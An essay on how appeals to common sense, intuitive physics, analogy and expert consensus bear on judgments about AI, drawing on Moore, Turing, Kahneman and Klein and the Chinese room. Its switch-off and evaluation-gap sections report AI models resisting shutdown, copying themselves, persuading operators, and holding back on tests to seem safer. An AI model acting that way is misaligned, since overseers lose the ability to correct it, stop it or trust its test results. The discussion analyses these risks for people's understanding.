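# Appeals to common sense, intuitive physics, analogy and consensus in judging AI

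## The three kinds of appeal and the terms needed to weigh them

People often have to judge what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, or how dangerous it may become, without a test that would settle the matter. Sceptics and people who are alarmed both then reason from everyday experience, from physics, from a comparison with something familiar, or from what other people believe. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied these ways of reasoning, mostly for reasons unconnected with AI, and their work helps to show when such an appeal is a good reason for belief.

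"We can always switch it off" is an appeal to common sense, based on everyday experience with appliances that can be unplugged. Officials at the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office raised it with a visitor they had invited to discuss AI, who recounts the meeting in *Can't we just unplug it?*. Anyone who accepts it must also believe that the people running a dangerous system will notice the danger in time, and that they will be able and willing to cut the power wherever the system runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dispute all three assumptions in *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

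"An ice cube in hot water will melt, whatever path the molecules take" paraphrases a passage in the same book. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to explain what they call an easy call, an outcome one can predict without being able to predict the path to it. Nobody doubts the physics, but the hearer has to accept by analogy, without a test, that building superhuman AI has an equally predictable end. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, praises the passage but complains that the comparison suggests a level of confidence appropriate to natural law.

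"Most experts agree" is an appeal to consensus. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to shape, puts these words above a list of things AI can do and a list of things it cannot. The second list includes maths and science problems that require novel insight. A reader who takes this list on trust assumes that the experts have seen the relevant evidence, that they read it correctly, and that it has not changed since.

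### Common sense, physics, analogy and consensus

Common sense means the beliefs and ways of judging that most people share and hold without special study. The usual definition, "what all sensible people know", is circular because people recognise who is sensible by their common sense, as the University of Pennsylvania's Computational Social Science Lab (CSSLab) points out in *How "Common" is Common Sense?*. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the lab avoided this problem by asking people what they believed. In their study, described in CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, 2,046 participants each rated 50 claims from a pool of 4,407, saying whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most others would. Agreement was strongest on plain factual statements about physical reality. When Whiting and Watts looked for groups of people who all accepted the same set of claims, most of the groups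 they found were small or shared only a few claims.

*Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) reports from the same data that 12 of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. Calling something common sense is therefore a factual claim about other people, and it may be wrong. The claim is more likely to be right for "a machine without power stops" than for "a company would cut the power in time".

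Consensus is agreement within a group, whatever led its members to agree. Unlike common sense, it may be limited to a small group and concern a subject that takes years to learn. Nguyen and colleagues scored whether respondents agreed with the majority separately from whether they knew what the majority thought. This distinction is useful for judging AI too, because a person can accurately report an expert consensus and still reject it.

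Intuitive physics is the set of untaught expectations people have about how objects move, fall, collide and change. Tomer Ullman, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treats it as a major part of common sense. It is quick and mostly reliable, but it goes wrong in predictable ways. When researchers showed people a drawing of a ball rolling through a spiral tube and asked them to draw its path after it left the tube, many, including physics students, drew a curve. The ball actually leaves in a straight line, as Newton's laws of motion require. Physical law means tested scientific physics, which includes Newton's laws. Intuitive physics agrees with it about the ice cube but not about the ball, so anyone who invokes "physics" in an argument should make clear which of the two they mean.

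Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, even if the elements are not much alike. Paul Bartha describes how such a likeness is used to draw a conclusion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*. A familiar thing, the source, is like an unfamiliar thing, the target, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too, or one like it. The support this gives the conclusion ranges from very strong to very weak. Engineers have predicted stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flow in a system of pipes, and the support there is strong because the two problems share their equations. A weak example is the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth,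 they circle the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

One sentence can combine several of these appeals. "We can always switch it off" states a common-sense belief and also draws an analogy, with the household appliance as the source and a future AI as the target.

### Language models, capabilities and risks

Most of the arguments concern large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to predict text, then train them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The core of a model is a list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless.

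Gradient descent is the training method that makes the weights useful. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. The training program measures the error, which is large when the model gave the real continuation a low probability. It then works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

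new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

The program repeats this billions of times, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Bengio and colleagues describe training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then reward the model for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. They may also connect the model to a web browser, a memory and other software to create an AI agent, a system that can pursue a goal over many steps.

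Engineers never write out an AI model's behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues note that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Most everyday machines do what somebody designed them to do, which is one reason to be careful about applying common sense about machines to AI.

A capability is what an AI system can do when somebody uses it well, not what it usually does. A bad answer to a careless question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, while one real success is enough to show that it has the capability, provided nobody gave it the answer. Bengio and colleagues define risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so an improbable event can still be a large risk. Greater capability does not automatically mean greater risk, because much depends on what the system tends to do and what safeguards surround it.

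### Why direct evidence is often missing

Anyone can test whether a current model can summarise a contract by giving it one, so an argument from common sense or analogy adds little. Such arguments carry weight in the AI debate because many of its central questions cannot be tested this way.

Much of the argument is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, which cannot be tested because it does not exist. In other cases the test would itself be the disaster, since finding out whether people could stop an AI from seizing control would require letting a capable one try. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that Quirk quotes, imagine a gap between AI too weak to kill everyone and AI strong enough to do it, and write that ideas "can only be tested before the gap". Even if AI grows stronger by small steps, a trial on a system that is safe to test still differs from the real case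 in the respect that makes the real case worrying.

The results of tests that developers can run may also fail to carry over to real use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Test questions sometimes turn up in the training data, and many tests cover only a narrow set of tasks. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy website, adds that the test environment may differ from the real world. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use. Leaked questions inflate a model's score, but a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could hold back and look safer than it is.

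Governments that regulate AI early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Officials who have to decide before the data are conclusive are likely to ask whether an AI system can simply be unplugged.

### AI in late 2026

Even careful impressions of AI go out of date fast. The evidence in Bengio and colleagues' survey ends before December 2025. At that time, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and most experts thought AI could not complete projects lasting several days or solve problems needing novel insight.

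Progress up to that point had been quick. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of its six problems under competition-like conditions. The length of programming tasks that agents could manage rose from under ten minutes to half an hour in a year. Researchers cited by Bengio and colleagues estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate it more than triples in a year, so the limits of December 2025 are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

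AI's dangerous abilities have grown along with its useful ones. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could exploit, in real software. Criminal groups and attackers associated with states were already using AI in their operations. It was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

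Anyone who now repeats "most experts agree that AI cannot solve problems requiring novel insight" is therefore relying on a judgment based on evidence about a year old, and should check it against newer results first. Research on AI's shortcomings needs the same check. Nguyen and colleagues found that 24 of 34 language models scored below the median person on their measure of common sense, but those models were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, several generations behind the current ones.

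### Bayes's rule in odds form

To compare appeals of such different kinds it helps to have one measure of how much a piece of evidence should move a belief. Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, supplies it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

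posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how probable the claim was before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds describe how probable it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a planned AI system will be able to run a small company unaided, and then hears an experienced engineer predict that it will. Suppose such engineers make this prediction 60 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the original odds of 1/9 by 3 gives odds of 1/3, which is a probability of 25 percent. If engineers would make the prediction 60 percent of the time in either case, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent, however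 sincere and well qualified the engineer is.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 10% | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4% | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 53% | 91% |

The two starting points lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. The philosopher James Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), observes that people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis was initially can still agree about how well it predicts the data. In a dispute about AI, it helps to know whether people disagree about the initial probability or about how well the hypothesis predicts the data. Joyce also gives an example of strong evidence that leaves a claim improbable. A randomly chosen American had about a 0.9 percent chance of dying during the year 2000. The evidence that the person was 75 or older has a likelihood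 ratio of about 10, but it raises the chance of death only to about 8 percent.

By this rule, the fact that people make an appeal or find it convincing supports a claim only if they would be less likely to do so if the claim were false. How convincing an appeal feels is a poor guide to whether it meets this condition. The curved path seemed right to many of the people who drew it, though the actual path was straight. A reader may find the ice cube comparison compelling whether or not the future of AI resembles a melting ice cube, and an official may find the plug reassuring whether or not it would work.

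In an analogy, the evidence is the likeness between the things compared. Planets circle the sun whether or not anything lives on them, so that part of Reid's comparison has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The ratios for a medical test come from counting patients. For most claims about future AI, nobody can count anything comparable, so a precise ratio would be unjustified. A rough answer to "how often would people say this if it were false?" is still better than none, and records such as expert forecasts whose dates have passed can sometimes improve it.

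## When common sense counts as evidence

Hardly anybody would say "I have two hands" if it were false, so hearing someone say it is excellent evidence that it is true. Some philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century that beliefs like this are more certain than the premises of any argument against them. If a belief about AI were that certain, a person could keep it and disregard even a clever argument against it.

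### Reid and Moore

Thomas Reid held that common-sense beliefs are justified until someone shows otherwise. Immanuel Kant thought that nobody should appeal to common sense to settle a philosophical dispute, as van Woudenberg and Peels note in *Why Common Sense Matters*. Keith Lehrer later objected that Reid's rule favours whatever people already believe. In a passage that Lycan quotes in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, Lehrer asks why the sceptic's hypothesis should not also count as innocent until proven guilty.

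The English philosopher G. E. Moore defended common sense in a way that does not need Reid's presumption. Moore's *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925) opens with a list of things he claimed to know with certainty. These included that he had a body, which had been smaller at birth and had never been far from the surface of the earth, and that the earth had existed for many years before that, with many other people living and dying on it. In an essay reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers* (1962), Moore claimed to prove that things exist outside our minds by holding up one hand and then the other. He held that such a proof requires a premise that differs from the conclusion, a conclusion that follows from the premise, and a person giving the proof who knows the premise and does not merely believe it.

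Many readers have felt that this begs the question. Lycan replies that a valid argument shows only that nobody can consistently accept its premises and deny its conclusion, so the reader still has to choose between accepting the conclusion and rejecting a premise. For example, J. M. E. McTaggart argued that time is unreal. If he was right, Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. But Moore remembered having breakfast first, as he did every day, while McTaggart relied on an abstract premise about what sort of property "being past" is. Moore could be far surer of his breakfast than of that premise, so he could conclude that McTaggart's argument contained a mistake without finding it.

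Probability theory supports Lycan's point. The premises of a valid argument cannot all be true unless the conclusion is true, so they cannot be jointly more probable than the conclusion. Someone who gives "time is unreal" one chance in a million must give McTaggart's premises at most the same chance of all being true. The rule also works against common sense, because anyone who thinks the premises are 60 percent likely to all be true must give the conclusion a probability of at least 60 percent.

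David Lewis called beliefs like Moore's "Moorean facts", things we know better than any premise of a philosophical argument against them. Kelly (2005) examines this definition in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*. These beliefs are so secure because many separate checks support them, not only a strong feeling. In *So, Was Moore Basically Right?* (2025), Crispin Wright gives the example of a pen on a desk. The person who sees it may also remember putting it there five minutes ago and know that nobody has come into the room since. Most everyday beliefs have similar support.

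### Kelly's defence and Rinard's reply

In *Common Sense as Evidence* (2008), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly defends Moore's method against the charge that it licenses dogmatism. He argues that people should take account of everything they know, including what they knew before they heard any philosophy. A detective who ignores every clue that is less than completely certain may accuse the wrong suspect. Kelly's argument does not protect prejudices, because they are not knowledge, even when they feel exactly like it. He concedes that people overestimate their knowledge far more often than they underestimate it, and that much of what passes for common sense changes. People once took for granted false beliefs about the shape of the earth and the relative intelligence of races. He defends only a "Hard Core" that does not vary with time and place, such as the belief that many people have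 lived on the earth.

Kelly thinks science can overturn common sense more easily than philosophy can, because a scientific theory can make a surprising prediction that anybody can check. Bayes's rule shows how much a successful prediction can shift the odds. Suppose the odds on a theory are 1 to 10,000, and it predicts, with near certainty, something that would otherwise happen once in 100,000 trials. If the prediction comes true on the first trial, the likelihood ratio is 100,000 and the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the theory. A philosophical theory on which chairs do not exist makes no such prediction, since its supporters expect to have the same experiences as everybody else.

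In *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, Rinard replies that science depends on philosophy. According to special relativity, two events can happen at the same time in one frame of reference and at different times in another, and neither frame is the correct one. That conflicts with common sense. A rival neo-Lorentzian theory holds that one frame is correct, but it makes all the same predictions, so no experiment can decide between the two. Most scientists choose special relativity because it is simpler, and "prefer the simpler theory" is a philosophical principle. Rinard concludes that if this principle can defeat a common-sense belief, an argument made up entirely of such principles could do so too.

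She also gives examples of beliefs that seem obvious but are false. One is that there are more positive whole numbers than even ones. The two sets pair off one to one, which is how mathematicians define having the same size. Another is a gambler's belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. He may have made that judgment hundreds of times, but a single abstract principle, that separate tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to land either way, shows that he was wrong every time.

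Rinard is right that nobody should dismiss an argument just because it is abstract. But an argument can be too weak to overturn a common-sense belief even if each of its premises is more likely than the belief, because the doubts about the premises add up. Suppose the belief looks 90 percent likely, and an argument against it has three independent premises that each look 95 percent likely. The chance that at least one premise is false is about 14 percent, compared with 10 percent for the belief, so it is more reasonable to doubt the argument. Many arguments about AI, both reassuring and alarming, have more than three premises.

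### Is any belief about AI that certain?

Lycan lists seven marks of a belief of Moore's kind. It is about something a person noticed at a particular time and place, and it uses no concept that takes special schooling to learn. Almost everybody would agree with a general version of it, and almost everybody accepts some particular case. The general version is too obvious to be worth saying, and a person who denied it would seem disturbed rather than mistaken. People also tend to keep believing it despite convincing indirect evidence that it is false.

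"The lamp went out when I pulled the plug" has these marks, and "the chatbot answered me this morning" has most of them. "Computers cannot really think" and "a superhuman AI would kill us all" have hardly any. Neither describes something anyone has noticed at a particular time and place, and sane people deny both. They also fail Moore's condition that a person must know the premise, not merely believe it.

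Moore's defence therefore covers only modest observations about AI, but these can still defeat ambitious arguments. Suppose somebody argues from the nature of computation that no language model could solve a hard mathematical problem it had not seen before. The gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad show that this conclusion is false, so at least one premise must be false, and we can reject the argument without knowing which. An argument that AI is dangerous would fail in the same way if it implied that a model released two years ago must have seized control by now.

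New evidence can destroy knowledge. Kelly imagines someone who learns that a coin is fair by flipping it many times and getting the usual mix of heads and tails. If a very long run of heads follows, it would be dogmatic to reason "I know the coin is fair, so this run must be misleading", because the person no longer knows it. Kelly contrasts this with letters that arrive at his house for a Frederick Jacobs. They are some evidence that Jacobs lives there, but Kelly can ignore them because he still knows who lives in his house. Someone who said in 2010 that no computer could write a passable essay may well have known it. Fluent essays from a chatbot undo that knowledge, as the run of heads does, so it is a mistake to dismiss them the way Kelly dismisses the letters.

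### Turing on what machines will never do

Most confident general beliefs about machines must come from somewhere other than the hard core of common sense. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing asks "Can machines think?" He observes that if the ordinary use of the words settled the matter, a Gallup poll could answer the question, which he calls absurd. He proposes instead a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A poll can establish what people believe or how they use the word "think", but both can change while the machines stay the same. Turing expected educated opinion to change so much by the end of the century that people could speak of thinking machines without being contradicted. A poll also gives every answer equal weight, unlike Nick Beckstead's "elite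 common sense", which is the combined reasoning standards of people who are trustworthy by widely accepted signs.

Turing then considered claims of the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X". His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. People usually gave no reasons for these claims, and Turing thought that most of them rested on induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. A man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime. They are ugly, each does one narrow job, and they are useless for even a slightly different one. He concludes that all machines must be like this, usually without noticing that he has drawn a conclusion, and Turing compares him to a burnt child who avoids fire.

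Thousands of cases are weak evidence here because they all come from a small part of what is possible. Turing says that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Meeting more English people makes such a child more confident but gives no evidence about France. The likelihood ratio is 1, because the child's neighbours would speak English whatever people spoke in France.

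Turing also attributed the limits of the familiar machines to their small storage. A machine that stores very little information cannot behave in many different ways, and until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare. The Manchester computer he worked with held about 165,000 binary digits, and he guessed that a billion would be enough for a machine to do well in his test. A language model with hundreds of billions of weights takes up thousands of times that much storage, so experience of typewriters and washing machines is a poor guide to it.

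This diagnosis shows that a belief has weak support, not that it is false. A child who has never left England may still be right that everybody in the next village speaks English. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. His diagnosis also applies to some AI enthusiasts. Someone who has watched AI improve every year for a decade and concludes that it will keep improving until it can do everything is generalising from one short period.

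A related belief is that machines never surprise us, because they do only what people program them to do. Turing traces it to Ada Lovelace, who wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what we know how to order it to perform. He replies that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He expected critics to answer that the machine deserves no credit for such surprises. But he thought the belief rests on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. A programmer can write every line of a program and still not know what it will do. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

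Turing expected that machines that learn would be even harder to follow, and that their teachers would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them. Engineers who train language models by gradient descent are in roughly this position. His critics are right that surprise doesn't show intelligence, since a die surprises people too. But surprise is evidence that people cannot predict a machine, which is enough to refute the belief that it is safe because its makers know what it will do.

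### When to trust a hunch

Some unspoken inductions are very good. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successes of fire commanders, spent several years trying to agree on when to trust such a hunch. Their *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person can notice reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The nurses met both conditions. People who pick individual stocks fail the first, because any public clue to a stock's future price would already have affected the price. Confidence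 is a poor substitute for either condition, since it often depends on how consistent the information is, even when the information is bad.

A programmer who uses an AI coding tool every day meets both conditions fairly well. The code runs or crashes, often within minutes, and after hundreds of attempts the programmer has a useful sense of which jobs the tool will get right. That sense is less reliable for faults that take months to appear, such as security flaws, and each new version of the tool makes part of it outdated. Kahneman and Klein also warn that skill at one task may not extend to a related one. Auditors, for example, can be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a programmer can judge the current tool very well and have no special insight into what such tools will do in five years.

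An ordinary chatbot user gets good feedback on some questions and almost none on others. Someone who cooks from a bad recipe finds out at dinner, but a wrong answer about a rash or a rental contract may read as smoothly as a right one, and the user may never discover the error. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein, following the psychologist Robin Hogarth, call environments where this happens "wicked". Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease. A user who asks the chatbot whether it is sure of an answer may also gain confidence without gaining accuracy. Experiments have measured how far people misjudge these systems.

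Nobody has practice judging an AI that is more able than people at everything. There are no past cases from which to learn the signs, and no feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar difficulty with long-term political forecasts, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts made them no better than untrained newspaper readers did. A feeling that such an AI would obviously be harmless isn't based on past cases or feedback, and neither is a feeling of dread. This objection applies to hunches, not to arguments whose premises other people can examine one at a time.

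### The switch-off argument

"We can always switch it off" can be a hunch, but it can also be an argument with four premises:

1. A machine without power stops.
2. Somebody will notice that an AI system is dangerous before it has done serious harm.
3. People can cut the power everywhere the system is running.
4. The people who can cut the power will choose to do it.

The first premise is as close to a Moorean fact as anything in the debate about AI. Everybody has seen a lamp or a laptop shut off when it loses power, and the chips that run an AI need electricity however capable the AI is.

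Experience with appliances also supports the second premise, because their faults are often easy to notice, as when a toaster smokes. The premise holds for a chatbot that starts insulting customers, because they will soon complain. It is weaker when the harm is slow or hidden, as when an AI agent leaks a few company files every week. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, so operators may be slow to suspect a system that has worked well for years. A system that can detect when people are testing it could also behave well until they stop.

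The third premise is true of a robot in a factory and of a program on a single computer. It is also largely true of a model that only its developer runs, because the developer controls the data centres and can withdraw the service from everybody at once. It is false once many copies are held by different people. A model's weights are a file, and if the developer publishes the file, or a thief takes it, other people can run the model on their own machines. Computer viruses are then a better analogy than toasters, because unplugging one infected computer leaves the others infected. Unlike viruses, though, the largest models need expensive specialised chips, so a government might be able to find most of the places where they could run.

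Turning off a kettle costs nobody more than a cup of tea, so everyday experience makes the fourth premise look safer than it is. Suppose a hospital group relies on an AI system to schedule operations and check prescriptions, and an engineer reports that it may be dangerous. Switching it off will certainly do damage, while the danger is only possible. If the managers simply compare expected costs, they will cut the power when

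probability that the danger is real > cost of switching off ÷ cost of the harm

If the possible harm is $1 billion and a shutdown costs $10 million, a 1 percent chance of real danger is enough to justify switching the system off. If the hospitals come to depend on the system so heavily that a shutdown would cost $400 million, the managers will wait until the chance reaches 40 percent, even though the system is no safer and can still be switched off.

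Even if an AI doesn't resist being shut down, some people may want to keep a dangerous system on no matter what the engineers report. A company may earn most of its income from it, an army may fear that a rival will keep its own system running, and a criminal may be using it because it does harm. A sufficiently capable system might also act to keep itself running, by persuading an operator to leave it on or by copying itself elsewhere. In laboratory tests, mostly in contrived situations, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

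Suppose that for some system the first premise is certain, and each of the other three is 90 percent likely given the ones before it. The argument then has about a 73 percent chance of working (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This may be good enough for a system that recommends films, but it is poor protection against one that could kill many people. A weak switch-off argument removes one reason for thinking that any danger would not matter, but it does not show that a system is dangerous.

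People can make the last three premises more likely to be true. A hospital can keep a manual procedure ready and practise it, which makes switching off the system less disruptive and gives staff some of the experience they lack. A developer can guard the weights and decide in advance who has the authority to stop the service. Kahneman and Klein recommend an exercise of Klein's called a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member takes two minutes to write down why. Officials who are reassured by the option of pulling the plug could imagine that somebody tried it and the system kept running, and then list possible reasons.

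## Intuitive physics and its errors about scale, speed and growth

The safest premise in the switch-off argument, that a machine without power stops, comes from intuitive physics. People use the same kind of knowledge to stack dishes in a drying rack or walk across rough ground, and they seldom go wrong. Yet many make elementary mistakes when a psychologist asks where a falling ball will go. The pattern of these mistakes matters for AI because some popular arguments depend on what seems physically obvious, for example that a great many simple steps could never add up to thought, or that next year's progress will look much like last year's.

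### Curved tubes and dropped balls

In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green published *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces*, the source of the spiral-tube problem. Across this study and a follow-up, about 36 percent of answers had the ball following a curved path after it left the tube, although nothing pushes it sideways at that point. Among people who had never studied physics, the figure was 49 percent.

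McCloskey and Caramazza thought that these people were applying a theory in which a push gives an object an inner force, or impetus, that keeps it moving in the same manner until the impetus wears off. A ball leaving a spiral would then keep curving for a while. Medieval scholars believed something similar. Other psychologists doubt that people hold any such theory. They suspect that people answer from memory of similar scenes and mention impetus only when they have to justify the answer.

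McCloskey, Allyson Washburn and Linda Felch studied a different mistake in *Intuitive Physics: The Straight-Down Belief and Its Origin* (1983). About half of the students McCloskey asked thought that a ball dropped by a person walking at a steady pace would fall straight down from the point of release. In fact the ball keeps the forward speed it had in the walker's hand. If the walker is moving at 1.5 metres per second and the ball falls one metre, it takes about 0.45 seconds to land and travels almost 70 centimetres forward.

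McCloskey and his colleagues concluded that experience may partly cause the belief that a ball dropped by someone walking falls straight down. An onlooker tends to judge the ball's movement against the walker, who is moving forward at the same speed, and so sees the ball fall straight down or even slightly backward. Seeing people drop things many times therefore does little to correct the belief.

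### Simulation in the head

People do much better when they predict where a billiard ball will roll, how a liquid will pour or whether a tower of blocks will stand. To explain this, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding* (2013) that the mind works rather like the software that moves objects in a computer game. A person who looks at a tower roughly estimates each block's position and weight, then simulates what happens next in small steps. Because the estimates are uncertain, the mind repeats the simulation with slightly different values. If the tower collapses in eight runs out of ten, the person judges that it will probably fall.

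The simulation account explains some errors as well as the successes. If a stable tower is so finely balanced that slightly misjudging one block's position makes it collapse in most of the simulated runs, it will look as if it is about to fall. People may also skip the simulation and use a quick rule, which takes less effort but goes wrong more often. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example "If it's tall, it'll fall". Psychologists disagree about how much of intuitive physics is simulation. Critics point to inconsistencies that a realistic simulation would not produce, such as people rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

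Many people cannot draw the path of a ball correctly, which is odd if they carry a good simulator in their heads. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul gave 32 students one problem in three forms. A ball swings on a cord, the cord breaks at some point in the swing, and the ball flies off. In one task, the students watched the pendulum on a screen and moved a bucket to catch the ball. In another, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut the cord. The screen hid the ball's fall in both tasks, so they had to predict it. Afterwards they drew the ball's path on paper for four positions of the pendulum.

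A model that combined Newton's laws with some uncertainty best fit how 24 of the 32 students caught and released the ball. Only seven students drew paths that were at least roughly right, and only two drew all four correctly. The drawings did not match how the same students caught the ball. They also varied a good deal between students, and none fitted the impetus theory.

Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults were better at picking the right path for a ball leaving a curved tube when they watched it move than when they looked at still pictures. But when Smith and colleagues showed a new group the swinging pendulum before asking them to draw, only their idea of the ball's speed changed, and their drawings did not follow more accurate principles. People seem to have at least two stores of physical knowledge, an accurate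 one they use to catch a ball and a poorer one they use to draw or explain its path.

Intuitive physics therefore works best for middle-sized objects at everyday speeds, especially when people can watch or handle them. Outside that range it fails systematically, because people apply what holds inside it. For instance, they picture a very large thing as a small thing enlarged, which is why a film about an ant the size of a car doesn't look absurd. An ant 1,000 times longer than usual would weigh a billion times as much, but its legs would have only a million times the cross-section. Each square millimetre of leg would have to carry 1,000 times the normal load, and the legs would give way. Asking more people doesn't protect against this kind of error, because most of them will make it too.

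People encounter arguments about future AI as words and pictures, not as something they can catch or release. If the pendulum experiment is any guide, they judge those arguments with the less accurate of their two kinds of knowledge.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who died in 1716, asked his readers to imagine a thinking machine enlarged until they could walk into it like a mill. He said they would see parts pushing against one another and nothing that could explain a perception. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published a similar thought experiment that in effect changed the machine's speed rather than its size. It has become one of the best-known arguments against thinking machines.

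Searle imagines himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in strings of symbols which, unknown to him, are questions. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes other symbols back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

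1. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anything that ran the program would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough.

Searle calls the most common objection the systems reply. According to this reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and would still not know the Chinese word for a hamburger. Some critics respond that running the program might then create a second mind, and that Searle's ignorance is no evidence about what that mind understands.

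Another objection supposes that the program copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replies by replacing the rule book with a huge arrangement of water pipes, one connection for each synapse, and a man who opens and shuts the valves. He finds it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The man's ignorance no longer matters much, because he is only turning taps, and the argument now depends almost entirely on the feeling that plumbing cannot understand anything. That feeling is intuitive physics applied to a system unlike any plumbing anyone has seen.

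According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle imagines a man who gets so good at following instructions for answering in Chinese that outsiders cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. A language model with 200 billion weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each weight to produce a single word, or 400 billion steps. A man who did one step every second and never slept would need nearly 13,000 years per word. Searle's conclusion feels obvious because readers picture him at a desk with a rule book, not doing a calculation on this scale.

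Such stories can also prompt the opposite intuition. The philosopher David Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another could produce somebody who understands English.

### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle in 1990 with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. In it, a man wants to refute James Clerk Maxwell's nineteenth-century proposal that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A moving magnet produces such waves, so he shakes a magnet in a dark room. The room stays dark, and he concludes that magnetic forces, however they move, are not enough to make light.

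The experiment is sound, but the conclusion is wrong because the man moves the magnet far too slowly to make visible light. Everyday experience with magnets gives no hint of how much faster he would have to move it. If he waves it twice a second, it produces waves about 150,000 kilometres long. Red light, the lowest-frequency light people can see, goes through about 400 trillion cycles a second, so he would have to move his arm about 200 trillion times faster.

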